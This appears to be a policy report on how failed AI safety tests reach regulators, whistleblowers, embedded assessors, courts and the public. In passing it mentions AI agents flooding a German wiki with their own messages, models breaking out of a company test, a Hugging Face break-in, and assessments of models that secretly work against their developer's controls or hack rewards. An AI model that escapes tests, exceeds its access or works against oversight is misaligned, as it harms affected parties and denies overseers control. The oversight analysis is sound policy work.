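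New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. It largely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban, the provision under which a failed test could have led directly to a halt.

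### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand a developer's documents and access to source code, and can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

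The Commission can therefore both run a test and act on the result, which neither American state can do under these laws. But its power over sales depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, and a developer that accepts a restriction there can still sell the same model elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, so a developer can argue that a failure during an internal evaluation is outside the Commission's authority.

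### Whistleblower protection from the employee's side

These authorities depend heavily on what developers tell them. Suppose a tester at a Californian developer sees a model fail a biology test and then finds no trace of the result in the published report. SB 53 protects the tester for telling some people but not others:

| Whom the tester tells | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes |
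| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide | Yes, with monthly updates on the investigation |
| A journalist, an outside researcher or a customer | No |

The tester must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The missing biology result would probably qualify. A tester who thought a chatbot was too flattering, as some OpenAI testers did in April 2025, would have a much weaker case.

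The protection also covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same result would have to rely on an older California law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Contractors have less protection, and outside testers are often contractors.

If the company fires the tester, the tester can sue, ask the court to order the company to stop retaliating, and recover legal fees if the suit succeeds. The tester has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway.

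Going to the press is much riskier. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Companies have some good reasons for such rules, since a leaked biology test could help someone cause harm. But if a tester reports to the Attorney General and nothing happens, SB 53 protects no further step. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026, protects people, including contractors, who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

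The Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53 is not due until 2027, so nobody outside the state government yet knows how often employees have used the law. The record before the law is not encouraging. Until reporters exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

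Experience in finance also suggests that employees should not expect too much from legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron fraud, was meant to protect American whistleblowers. The law professor Richard Moberly examined its first three years and found that only 3.6 per cent of employees who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage. Many lost on technical points, such as missing a deadline or working for a company that the law did not cover. SB 53 defines protected employees narrowly, so AI companies could raise similar defences.

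### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

OpenAI's voluntary deadlines fill part of the gap that the laws leave:

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | State officials or another authority |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar incident | 72 hours | New York officials |
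| EU code | A serious security breach, or serious harm | 5 days for the breach, up to 15 for some kinds of harm | EU and national officials |
| OpenAI's own process | A case of misbehaviour that staff judge fit to report | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed deadline for complex cases | The public |

OpenAI's process covers incidents that harmed nobody, and Fried and Sabin report that it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. The legal categories can miss such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that when OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages, the episode fitted neither of the code's categories for security breaches and serious harm. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks without saying anything.

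A short deadline does little good if staff take months to notice or classify an incident. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 happened in October 2025. The company also enforces the deadlines itself, so an outsider who suspects it has missed one has nobody to complain to.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Trump administration's framework for advanced AI contains no procedure for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House planned to keep the framework secret.

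An individual member of Congress can question a company but cannot issue a subpoena, so the company need not answer fully. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August about its security incidents and requested the logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later without the logs, and Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient".

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A person inside the company can see much more than a legislator can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Outsiders cannot check these procedures by sending questions to the model.

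Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that its own tests missed |
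| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Models' internal activity during training |

This access should help most against selective reporting and weak testing. An assessor who can see old test records can compare the tests OpenAI ran with what it published, and ask whether a test was hard enough to find the fault.

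OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes refusals harder to hide. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

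Apollo Research has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But if an employee contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

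The restriction on conversations matters because a worried tester might find an outside assessor more approachable than the Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't list outside assessors among the people employees can safely report to, so a tester who approached one would have neither confidentiality nor clear legal protection.

OpenAI has less control over the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

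Transluce has editorial control too, but it cannot publish any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because a published failure could most easily hold back a model before its release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will see them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long wait mainly benefits the company if the finding is that its tests are too weak.

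If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. No outside body makes the final decision, and the assessors have not announced any power to block a release or stop a training run.

Conflicts of interest vary between the four. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI must approve the individual staff. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire is the least independent, since its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire refused. He welcomes the programme but concludes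 that it falls short of Altman's promise.

An assessor without a veto can still have some influence. NPR reports that a recent outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. But this influence depends on a report with definite findings, and OpenAI can limit what its assessors are able to say.

### Comparing companies with the AI Safety Index

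Embedded assessors cannot show how OpenAI compares with developers that admit nobody. The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies, using 37 indicators. Seven experts review public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averages their grades. These are some of the results from summer 2026:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
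|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It campaigns on the dangers of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute also organised, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither measures how a company treats a failed test. The reviewers also weight the evidence as they see fit, so a gap as small as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI should not count for much. The gap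 between the top three companies and the bottom three, however, is too large to come from a couple of indicators.

The index is most useful for comparing rules that companies have published. It records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It finds no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a release decision.

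It is much less useful for finding concealed failures, because a company that hides a bad result leaves it out of both its documents and survey answers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran broad tests and used outside testers. The following month, OpenAI's models broke out of one of the company's tests.

### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

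The US government has stopped a release much faster than any of these checks could. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the safer successor to Mythos Preview, only days earlier. The withdrawal lasted 19 days.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and they are a poor substitute for a readiness test. National security is so broad a ground that a developer cannot work out from it what result would have been acceptable. The order might have been a sound response to Fable 5's hacking ability or a false alarm. Williams and Scurrell object that no independent evaluation body could contest the suspension or the return.

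About two weeks after the Commerce order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman agreed but told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. A request has no legal force by itself, but a company is unlikely to refuse one just after the government has shut down a rival's product.

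Both interventions drew on what developers had disclosed about their models' abilities. If officials intervene over alarming test results without having published criteria for doing so, a developer can make intervention less likely by testing less thoroughly or describing the results more mildly. Publishing criteria in advance would weaken that incentive, because a developer could instead show that its safeguards met them.

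### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its assessors. The state is not suing under SB 53, so its case can cover the Hugging Face break-in even if the incident fell below that law's reporting threshold. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring changes.

A lawsuit can uncover facts that other checks miss, because the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal records and have its employees testify under oath. Casar could not force OpenAI to do either. The suit could show when staff first saw warning signs and whether anybody softened them. However, the allegations are still unproven, and the case may take years, during which OpenAI will train and release many more models. A settlement could also keep much of the evidence private.

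### Do penalties discourage disclosure?

Developers can object to such suits and orders on the grounds that companies will admit less if admitting a failure brings a fine, a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal.

Suppose a failure would cost a company $10 million in fines and legal fees if it became known, plus a further $1 million fine if the company had concealed it. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, disclosure costs $10 million while concealment has an expected cost of 0.2 × $11 million, or $2.2 million, so the company can expect to save money by hiding the failure. Fines alone would reverse this only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $40 million. But if prompt disclosure reduced the cost of the failure to $1 million, the company would do better to disclose, even if the fine for concealment stayed at $1 million.

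Aviation uses this second approach. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake and told their own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The US aviation regulator started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

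The best evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports comes from Denmark, which made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and free of punishment in 2001. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers must previously have left most incidents unreported, because the number of incidents could not have risen 60-fold in a year. It is harder to show that such schemes prevent crashes. American airline travel became far safer in the decades after 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment also improved.

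Aviation's scheme would be harder to copy for frontier AI. NASA can disguise one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a report about an unusual break-in would probably identify the company. Aviation's scheme also mainly protects individuals. An AI company chooses how much to spend on monitoring and how quickly to release a model, so waiving its penalties could reward carelessness.

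Penalties for withholding or misstating information can also improve disclosure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies' disclosures about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity improved after prosecutions. The timing does not prove that the prosecutions caused the improvement, but it is evidence against the idea that enforcement always leads companies to hide information. The paper proposes adding AI incidents to the US rule that requires listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four days. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the paper was written, so covering them would first have required changing the law that lets large companies stay private.

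A workable rule for AI would protect testers who report failures and reduce a company's penalty if it reports promptly, before anyone else finds out. It would keep full penalties for concealing a failure or continuing after a known one, and reporting would never exempt an unsafe system from a halt. California's suit would be compatible with this rule, because Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI announced its own part, so OpenAI could not have claimed credit for reporting first. The six incidents OpenAI voluntarily disclosed in September are a better test of the rule, because if a state punished OpenAI for those, every other developer would have a reason to keep such incidents quiet.
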